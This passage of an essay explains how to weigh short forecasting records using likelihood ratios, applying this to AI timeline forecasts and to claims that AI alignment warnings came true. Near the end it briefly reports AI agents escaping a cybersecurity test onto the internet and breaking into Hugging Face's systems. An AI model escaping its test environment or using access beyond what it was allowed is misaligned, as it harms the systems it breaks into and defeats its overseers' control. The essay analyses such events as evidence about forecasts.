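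Suppose the listener begins with odds of 1 to 9 that the friend's intervals have 80% coverage rather than 50%. Before hearing any results, the listener should give the sixth interval a 53% chance of containing the outcome, which is 10% of 80% plus 90% of 50%.

In the best case, the friend wrote down all five predictions beforehand, they concerned unrelated jobs, and nobody disputes the rulings. The ratio is then 10.5, and the chance that the sixth interval contains the outcome rises to 66%, still well below the 80% that the friend will state.

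Suppose one of the hits is the friend's prediction that the plumber would come at noon, and the plumber came at 12:10. Counting it as a miss would cut the ratio to 2.6, as in the section on self-scoring. A listener who can't decide may leave it out, and the four remaining hits give a ratio of 6.6.

If the friend has no written list, the invented memory rates used earlier apply: 90% for hits and 40% for misses. Each remembered hit then multiplies the odds in the rule's favor by only 1.3, and four multiply them by 2.9. Reporting only the best of twenty rules would weaken the evidence similarly.

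Finally, the listener learns that all the predictions concerned the same street in the same year, and decides that one cause probably determined all the outcomes. The four hits then count as one, so the ratio is 1.3.

| What the listener has allowed for | Likelihood ratio | Probability of 80% coverage | Chance that the sixth interval is a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing heard yet | 1 | 10% | 53% |
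| Five clean, independent hits | 10.5 | 54% | 66% |
| One doubtful ruling left out | 6.6 | 42% | 63% |
| Selective memory as well | 2.9 | 24% | 57% |
| One common cause as well | 1.3 | 13% | 54% |

The friend announces "five out of five" in every row after the first, but this should raise the listener's estimate for the sixth prediction by either 13 percentage points or 1, depending on the answers to three or four questions.

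### What the trust is for

Whether 66% is enough depends on what the listener plans to do. Suppose that relying on the sixth interval brings a gain G if it is a hit and a loss L if it is a miss. Relying on it pays, on average, if the chance of a hit is greater than

L / (L + G)

Trying the rule again has almost no downside, so L is close to zero and almost any record justifies another try. Even the listener in the last row should let the friend write down a sixth prediction and see how it turns out.

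A bet needs more evidence. If the listener can stake £3 to win £2, the chance of a hit must be above 60%. The clean record and the one with a doubtful ruling meet this threshold, but the other two don't. The clean record therefore justifies a small bet, while the others hardly change the listener's trust in the rule. At £3 to win £1, the chance must be above 75%, and none of the four records meets that. A listener who started at odds of 1 to 9 would need a ratio of 45 to take that bet, which means nine straight hits or, on average, about 20 results.

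Some decisions, such as giving up a rented flat, can't be undone. Suppose the friend gives an 80% interval for when a new house will be finished, and the listener is thinking of giving up the flat on the interval's last day. If being homeless would be nineteen times as bad as paying an extra month's rent, the listener needs a 95% chance that the house will be ready. However good the friend's record is, an 80% interval can't provide that, because even perfectly calibrated 80% intervals miss a fifth of the time. If half of those misses are on the late side, the house has a 10% chance of being late.

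The listener should instead ask for a wider interval, stated at 90% or more, with at most a 5% chance of a miss on the late side. Five hits on 80% intervals are little evidence that this new level is accurate. When the stakes are this high, it is usually better to avoid relying on the interval, for example by getting a lease that can be extended by a month.

### Getting more from each question

A friend who can't wait for 12 results could put more detail in each prediction by stating five values, with a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance, respectively, that the outcome will fall below them. The judge can then see how far each outcome fell from the middle. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the rival hypothesis is that the friend's whole distribution is too narrow by a constant factor, so that an 80% interval would contain half the outcomes. The five values then reduce the number of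 results needed from about 12 to about 10, and a complete distribution reduces it to about 8.

This helps only modestly, because five points for one kitchen bill are still information about only one bill. The extra points are more useful for finding faults that a list of hits can't show, such as guessing too low every time. They may also increase overconfidence. Hu and Simmons (2019), in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, asked people to predict sports games or other participants' preferences and then measured how confident they were. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, writing down a full distribution usually made people *more* overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed.

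Short-dated questions save far more time. A friend who forecasts next week's deliveries can have 12 results in three months. Jotto999 recommended this approach for long-range forecasters without giving data. In Tetlock's study of political experts, calibration on short-term questions had a correlation of 0.53 with calibration on long-term ones, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein. A short-term record is therefore useful but incomplete, since it accounts for only about 28% of the variation in long-term calibration. The direction of the error can also change with the time horizon. In the economists' surveys, the same group was slightly underconfident about the next few quarters and overconfident about the year after.

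### Questions on which the rivals disagree

Choosing questions where two forecasts differ is the quickest method, as the bet on the old dogs showed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives a larger example, from a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by the time of the report. On four of the questions about AI progress, the two groups had given very different probabilities to the actual outcomes.

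| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio favouring experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on the MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on the QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, which is strong evidence from only four questions. But AI improved faster than either group expected, which is an obvious common cause of all four outcomes. If that cause alone decided them, the four questions together provide little more evidence than one, or between 2 and 4 to 1.

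The choice of subject also mattered. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, but someone who looked only at those four AI questions would have rated the experts higher, and someone who looked only at hydrogen would have rated the superforecasters higher.

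The tournament's organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about humanity's long-run survival to trust. So far it hasn't, because the most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried than the others. Nobody can check whether short-run skill helps with long-run forecasts until the long-run questions resolve.

### Signs of skill that need no outcomes

A listener can also look for skill before any outcome is known. Atanasov and Himmelstein tested many possible signs of skill on 515 members of the Good Judgment Project. They split each person's questions into two halves and checked how well a measure from one half predicted accuracy on the other. Past accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.74. People whose forecasts stayed close to the group's combined forecast also tended to be more accurate on the other half, with a correlation of 0.60,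 or 0.52 using only their first forecast on each question.

Agreement with the crowd is a sign of skill only if the crowd is good, and judging by agreement penalises anyone who is right when everyone else is wrong. Agreement also makes the friend less necessary. If the friend's interval for a kitchen bill matches what ten experienced neighbours would say, the listener could ask the neighbours instead. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

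*Coherence* means that a person's probabilities fit together. If a friend gives a 70% chance that the plumber will come by noon and a 60% chance that he will come by three, you can see the mistake before the plumber arrives. In one study of 75 forecasters, scores on an 18-question coherence test correlated with accuracy at 0.50. The correlation was weaker for reasoning tests, at about 0.27 in the Good Judgment data, and people's ratings of their own expertise did not correlate with accuracy. In Tetlock's study, the more famous experts were more overconfident.

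*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a 2025 preprint, combines several of these ideas in a one-hour test that accounts for 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, much more than any single sign does. However, the test includes some real forecasting questions, so part of it must wait for outcomes. According to a commentary on the preprint, the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. Identifying the worst may be more useful to a listener deciding whether to ignore the friend.

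These measures mostly rank people against each other, and a high rank doesn't mean someone is well calibrated. Most members of the Good Judgment Project were fairly well calibrated, and the best stood out by telling likely events from unlikely ones. The measures also describe the person, so they matter most when the method is a habit of judgement and hardly at all when it is a fixed formula that anyone could apply.

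This evidence belongs in the prior. Suppose the friend does well on a coherence test and usually agrees with experienced neighbours, so the listener starts at odds of 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 9. Five clean hits then give a 78% probability that the friend has 80% coverage, compared with 54% from the lower prior. If the listener allows for the doubtful ruling, the selective memory and the common cause, the same five hits raise the probability from 25% to only 30%.

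## Claims that AI timeline forecasts were vindicated

*AI timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as winning a mathematics competition or doing an AI researcher's job. Many of the shorter-range forecasts resolved in 2025 and 2026, and forecasters who expected fast or slow progress can both cite results that support their view. Most of these forecasters' records are about as short as the friend's.

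### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on only one bet, about whether an AI would be able to win gold under the contest's time limits at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

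The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two, which Christiano called one bit. A listener who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. Christiano agreed with that arithmetic but added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable to hardly change the weights. He had invited Yudkowsky to name a figure above 16% in advance if he wanted more credit, and Christiano settled on 16% after emailing him.

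How well Yudkowsky's forecast scores depends on whose forecast it is compared with. Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by July 2025, so the result favours Yudkowsky over them by 7 to 1, and even Christiano by 3.5 to 1. But an early prediction market on the question stood at 58% until one trader bet it down to 40%, and Yudkowsky loses to that market by at least 2.5 to 1.

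Christiano had also given less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of these Olympiads. Neither model solved problem 6 in 2025, so that question resolved as no. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for it, so nobody can calculate exactly how strongly the two results together favour either forecaster. Suppose both men thought that any AI able to solve the hardest problem would also win gold. Christiano's probability of gold without the hardest problem was then 8 − 4 = 4%. If Yudkowsky would have given the hardest problem 8%, his probability was 16 − 8 = 8%, and the results still favour him by 2 to 1. If he would have given it 12%, they favour neither man, and at 14% they favour Christiano. Christiano had written beforehand that gold without the hardest problem would move him towards Yudkowsky's view, but by less.

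AI systems solved the hardest problem a year after the deadline. Several got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's newsletter.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, thought the 2025 gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) revealed little. Its article *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by the US team's coach, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May 2025, and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024, though it worked outside the contest's time limits. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't show whether AI had improved on either result. It did show that the models were reliable, because they got five proofs right with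 one submission each.

This is consistent with Christiano's one bit. Epoch AI asked what the gold added to what people knew in early July 2025, while the bet compares forecasts made several years earlier, before most of the relevant news arrived. The easy exam matters for the bet too. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems. If the 2025 exam had also had two, the same models might have solved only four problems and missed gold, and Christiano would have won.

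### Benjamin Todd's five intervals

The writer Benjamin Todd has a record very similar to the friend's. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts and proven forecasters every month. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reviewed five of his interval forecasts that October and counted three hits and two misses. Both misses predicted much slower progress than occurred.

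| Forecast | Todd's median | Position in October 2026 | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | 32% | 94% in September | Miss, too slow |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 | Miss, too slow |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 6 hours | On track | Hit |
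| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Not given | 5.7% | Hit |
| Yearly revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Perhaps below his median | Hit |

The review doesn't state the confidence level of Todd's intervals, but they were most likely 50% intervals. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel typically asks members for the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below, and it asked about FrontierMath in this form. With 50% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would average two and a half hits out of five and get three or more half the time. Anyone who assumed they were 80% intervals, like the friend's, would wrongly think Todd had done slightly badly.

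Three hits and two misses favour 50% coverage over 30% by a likelihood ratio of 2.4 to 1, and over 80% by 1.5 to 1. Todd's record is therefore weak evidence that he is neither badly overconfident nor badly underconfident.

Two of the three hits also aren't final, because the questions about task length and revenue run to 31 December 2026. Counting only resolved questions, he had one hit and two misses in October. A calibrated forecaster who gave each prediction a 50% chance would also do that badly or worse half the time.

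The size of the misses is more informative than a count of them, which would treat the FrontierMath forecast the same way whether AI reached 45% or 94%. AI reached 94%, close to the 97% Todd had expected in 2030, more than three years early. He thinks he went wrong because AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and the faster one continued.

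Todd's larger claim is that nearly everyone made this mistake. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they had passed $100 billion by July.

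These errors are large, but the timing of the review makes them look more one-sided than they were. Benchmark records can only rise, so by October a forecast for December could already have proved too low, but not too high. Todd also reports that forecasts of slow change were right about the economy, where he and most others had expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. A listener should ask how many other bold predictions Schmidt has made. The critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", but we likewise can't tell from one bad call how often Marcus has been right to doubt such claims.

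### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra works at METR, which measures the *time horizon* of AI systems. This is the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI completes about half the time. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was just under five hours. Her forecast for the end of the year, published in Planned Obsolescence, had a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Her 60% interval was therefore 15 to about 40 hours.

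By March, she had abandoned her January interval. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and she guessed that AI would pass 100 hours by December. She was probably right that the interval was too low, but changing her mind didn't resolve the prediction. The measurement she was reacting to was also very uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains her whole January interval. If the year-end figure is as imprecise, METR may be unable to tell whether she was right. Her January forecast partly covers this case, because she put a result too long for METR to measure at her 80th percentile.

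She gave three more 60% intervals for the end of 2026.

| Quantity | Median | 60% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60–300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 1–7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists, in percentage points | +4 | −10 to +8 |

As of early December 2026, none of the four intervals has formally resolved. The revenue forecast looks like a hit, since two of the three companies had passed $100 billion by July. A calibrated forecaster would expect two or three hits out of four, so even the final score will provide little evidence. Cotra also gave a median of 169, without an interval, for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index stood at 154 in January and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she expected the recent trend to continue.

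Cotra also gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. When she checked in August, AI had clearly done two of the easier five, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem, and had probably done a third, making a simple commercial-quality visual novel. The other two, a four-minute film and a child's birthday party, were unsettled. Among the harder five, AI was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, but she thought it had beaten her prediction "in spirit" by proving results worthy of a top mathematics journal. Others replied that AI couldn't yet write the paper well enough.

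Planned Obsolescence summed this up as AI reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The number of completed tasks alone doesn't support that. If each of the easier tasks had the same chance of being completed in every month, a calibrated forecaster would have expected about three of them to be done by mid-August, and three were. Of the five harder tasks, a calibrated forecaster would have expected between zero and one, and there was one doubtful case. Her impression of faster progress comes from how easily AI did the mathematics, which a list of completed and uncompleted tasks doesn't show.

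The year before, her errors had been in the opposite direction. Her forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and too low on revenue.

She also gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 a leading AI company could fire its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. If this turns out to be false, the result will favour a sceptic who gave it 1% by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99/0.90). If it turns out to be true, the result will favour her over the sceptic by 10 to 1.

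### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes AI progress in stages of a few months, with AI automating coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports how fast reality is moving relative to the scenario instead of counting hits. A pace of 100% means reality is moving as fast as the scenario. When the graders first averaged within categories such as revenue or computing power, they got 58–66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

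The two methods give different figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The graders preferred the lower figures because they thought computing power was less central than what AI can do with it. Their reason is sensible, and they chose the method that made them look worse. The seven results also have much the same causes, so they shouldn't count as seven independent results.

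The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that AI would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon grew at either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace. The lower figure is based on the graph the team originally published, which contained an error, and the higher one on a corrected version. Readers in April 2025 saw the original graph, so a judge scoring the forecast should use that one. The corrected version is a better guide to how good the underlying model was.

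The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was so low mainly because the team had revised its estimate of where AI stood in April 2025. If progress starts further back than a forecaster thought, it takes longer to reach the expected point even at the expected speed. The low score therefore reflects a mistake about the starting point more than slow progress since then.

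By August the estimated pace had risen to roughly 70–90%, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. But they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-Bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. They had also begun to estimate the speed-up of research separately for public and internal AI. Dropping old items is reasonable when the aim is to measure the current pace, but readers can't tell from the two averages how much of the rise came from AI speeding up.

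Lifland and colleagues also listed clear misses. In their scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority, and they think they would have heard if this had happened. They called their forecast of rising public concern about AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen showed no rise. AI seemed to them a bigger public issue than a year before, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. Tetlock's experts also blamed the test, but Lifland's team still counted the miss in its grade.

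None of this tests calibration, because a pace has no stated confidence level and the scenario described the path its authors thought most likely, not the middle of their range. Kokotajlo also uses the pace to adjust the scenario's later dates. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI that could replace a company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This assumes that the pace stays the same and that the scenario is right about the order of events. A good match with the events of 2025 is only weak evidence for the second assumption, because the scenario's most disputed claims concern what happens after AI automates coding.

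### When a forecaster's change of mind looks like a result

The team has kept revising its dates for this AI programmer, which it calls the *Automated Coder*. The table shows two members' median dates from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and from the August update.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
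| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed slower forecasts to the original project, with a median of 2032 for a similar milestone. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes how the scenario team's forecasts drifted towards that position during 2025 and then "snapped back". FutureSearch's own median moved only from 2032 to 2031.

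By August 2026 the milestone had not arrived and none of these forecasts had resolved, so it was too early to say which forecasters had been right. A reader could have concluded in January that the slower forecasters had been right, and in August that the faster ones had, but neither conclusion was justified. Forecasters on both sides were reacting to the same news about AI, so when their forecasts changed in the same direction, they were not confirming one another.

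In August the team also clarified that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This condition is legitimate, but if the Automated Coder arrives late, someone will have to judge whether regulation delayed it or the forecast was wrong. It would be better to agree beforehand on how to make that judgment.

### Outside trackers and Situational Awareness

People outside the project have scored *AI 2027* as well. One independent tracker follows 53 predictions and, at its spring 2026 count, listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Its author reported that 51% were confirmed, ahead or on track. A supporter or a critic could quote a different but correct figure from the same table, because the share is 87% if the 22 emerging or not yet testable predictions are left out, and 26% if only confirmed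 predictions count.

FutureSearch's retrospective listed parallels between the scenario and real events instead of giving a score, because its author thought there was no good way to measure the accuracy of a story. Some parallels are close. In the scenario, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported the same about its model Claude Mythos Preview. Others are looser. The scenario has people sympathetic to AI safety losing their positions inside an AI project in 2027, and the retrospective matches this with the US government's attempt in 2026 to blacklist an entire company, Anthropic. The retrospective mentions one absence, China, but a list of parallels can't show how many other details failed to match.

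Two scorecards assess an older forecast, *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. The essay said it was "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. For *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude check the essay's main claims in March 2026. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) followed in June and judged three of eight predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

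The scorecards largely agree. Both found that investment was ahead of his predictions, benchmark scores were about where he expected and revenue was behind. Both also found that he was wrong to expect *open* models, which anyone can download, to fall far behind. But their agreement counts for less than agreement between two independent scorecards would, because the June scorecard grew out of a comment on the March one and its author also used Claude to gather the evidence.

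Whether Aschenbrenner was right about open models depends on how one reads his claim. In June, the best open models were three to six months behind the leading private ones. The June scorecard lists the prediction as wrong because his policy advice depended on a large and lasting gap. He was right if the claim is read more narrowly, as saying that the very best models would remain private.

An early verdict on a revenue forecast can quickly go out of date. Aschenbrenner predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The most generous estimate in March was $60 billion, and in June he was still rated "meaningfully behind" on the scorecard. But by Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. The prediction therefore came true roughly on time if it was about the industry, but if it was about a single company, it was still a miss in September, when Anthropic had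 about $65 billion.

The June scorecard states in advance what would change each verdict, and other reviews should do the same. The verdict on open models returns to "open" if they fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. The 2027 prediction is wrong if no AI has automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028. The author admits that "meaningful" still needs a definition and has asked readers to suggest one before the deadline.

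### A survey of 421 forecasters

All the records so far belong to people who became known for their views or chose to review themselves. A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, is less exposed to this selection because it scored everyone who answered. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025 between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results. The last column covers only the people who chose to add an 80% interval.

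| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% of 111 |
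| Americans naming technology as the main problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% of 111 |

Overall, 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, which is close to the stated 80% and far better than the finance executives' 36%. But there were only seven outcomes, and people who add an optional interval may be more careful than most. The organisers also revised the OSWorld result upwards after the analysis, so fewer of the OSWorld intervals may now contain it.

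The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by luck. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. Forecasts made before the announcement were well below the eventual score and those made afterwards were somewhat above it, so the errors largely cancelled out.

Respondents also said when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who said 2030 or earlier gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who said later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group that said later had a slightly better average accuracy score on the five benchmarks, 0.059 against −0.014, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

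This is a fair result for both sides, within limits. Half the respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so a "long" timeline here mostly meant the 2030s. We can't tell from the survey how people who expect them in 2080 would have done.

Epoch AI gives a reason why the two groups might not differ much. Some people have long timelines because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, but others expect scores to rise quickly and think high scores mean less than they seem to. Someone with the second view can forecast every benchmark correctly and still expect AI to take decades to replace most workers. An accurate benchmark forecast is then about equally probable whether the person's long-range view is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

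### Does near-term accuracy earn trust on long-range claims?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described earlier, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions (out of 172) was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

One reason may be that the participants differed little in skill. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend formula. If that formula does as well as the experts, a good score on these questions is weak evidence that a forecaster understands what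 would change the trend.

Many of the AI results also depend on a single trend. Olympiad gold and the rises in FrontierMath scores, task lengths and company revenue all followed improvements in a few companies' models, and they came faster than most people expected because the quicker trend of 2024 continued. If one forecaster gave that trend an 80% chance of continuing and another gave it 30%, its continuation favours the first by about 2.7 to 1, no matter how many benchmarks rose with it. If the trend breaks in 2027, people who forecast fast progress will miss on many questions at once, and those misses should also count as roughly one.

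The same caution applies to the experts who were too slow. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel that Todd had joined forecast in April and May 2026 how long a task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same experts gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it comes this century. Their error is a reason to move that date somewhat earlier, but it doesn't establish by how much, because the date depends on more than progress on software tasks.

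The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. It would take about eight independent results like that to reach a factor of two, which is what Yudkowsky gained from one gold medal. People who expect slow progress earn most of their credit in years when nothing dramatic happens, so a listener who remembers only the surprises will not give them that credit.

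A better test would use near-term questions on which people with different long-range views expect different answers. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

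## Claims that alignment predictions were vindicated

*AI alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. For more than twenty years, a small group of writers warned that this would go badly. In 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments and into another company's computers, many people said the warnings had come true. Such claims are harder to score than forecasts of benchmark results, because most of the warnings gave no dates or probabilities and were about systems that nobody had yet built.

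Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate shows how hard these claims can be to judge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* ("FOOM" is a nickname for sudden, runaway self-improvement by an AI) scores the debate statement by statement and sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc, the hand-built database that Hanson admired. A LessWrong commenter objected that the article interpreted Hanson's predictions in ways Hanson would not have accepted. The commenter read Hanson as implying that today's general-purpose neural networks couldn't work at all.

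Judges also choose different parts of the debate to score. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel judged that Hanson did better, because AI progress has needed huge amounts of computing power and data, whereas Yudkowsky imagined a small team succeeding with a few deep insights. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that Yudkowsky looked better, because a few dozen lines of general-purpose code now solve problems that Hanson expected to need separate, expert-built systems. Both have the facts right, but they disagree about which facts the debate was about, and neither debater had settled that in advance.

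To score a prediction like these, a judge has to supply the missing date, kind of system and probability. Several choices are reasonable, so the judge should report a range of likelihood ratios.

### The case for vindication

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The blogger Scott Alexander called the attack "the world's most predictable thing" in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026). But Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, listed five things she had been very wrong about beforehand, including its scale and what the agents were trying to do, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

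These reactions are compatible. Alexander meant that some AI would eventually do something of this kind, and Cotra was surprised by what this one did. But a broad prediction, like a wide interval, is only weak evidence of forecasting skill when it comes true.

The journalist Dylan Matthews made a more general case. In 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists, who look for the most useful ways to do good, and then wrote that he worried speculation about AI was distracting them from poverty and animal welfare. In 2026 he wrote that he had been plainly wrong. People he met at the conference had since bet their careers on AI before most experts took it seriously. One cofounded Anthropic and another founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. Matthews now takes the community's wild-sounding predictions much more seriously.

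This is real evidence, because if the community gave AI a 30% chance of becoming hugely important within about a decade and a typical journalist gave it 3%, the outcome favours the community by 10 to 1. However, most of that credit is for expecting AI to become powerful, not for predicting whether it would obey. Matthews also admits that he doesn't remember everyone he talked to, and those he does remember mostly became prominent.

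His choice of group matters too. He mentions the Extropians, a group of 1990s futurists, as a case of similar reasoning going badly wrong. Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two founders of the AI risk field, both wrote on the Extropians' mailing list. The same people can therefore belong to a group with a good record or a bad one, depending on how the group is defined.

Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's research institute, looked at predictions about alignment itself. Prompted by the Hugging Face attack, he had Anthropic's model Claude read four documents from before 2015 and assess how prescient they seemed by the summer of 2026. He summarised its findings as follows.

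| Document | Muehlhauser's summary of the AI's verdict |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's paper on AI as a global risk, drafted in 2006 | Problem mostly right, technology mostly wrong |
| Steve Omohundro's paper on "basic AI drives", 2008 | Some drives observed, in systems unlike those he expected |
| Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, drafted in 2013 | Problem mostly right, technology mostly wrong |
| A 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and three others | Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient |

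Muehlhauser said that he had not vetted the assessments, so they are a starting point for a judge, not a ruling.

Even if the verdicts are correct, it isn't obvious how much credit someone deserves for foreseeing the problem but not the technology. An argument's success in an unexpected kind of system is impressive if it was meant to cover any capable goal-seeking system, however people built it. But if the argument depended on programs that rewrite their own code, a similar outcome in a trained neural network may be partly a coincidence. A judge has to decide which kind of argument lies behind each claim.

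### Garfinkel's list of bad calls

Garfinkel wrote his post because he thought people were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI would kill everyone. He described two of Yudkowsky's predictions as fairly clear failures. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010, and in 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

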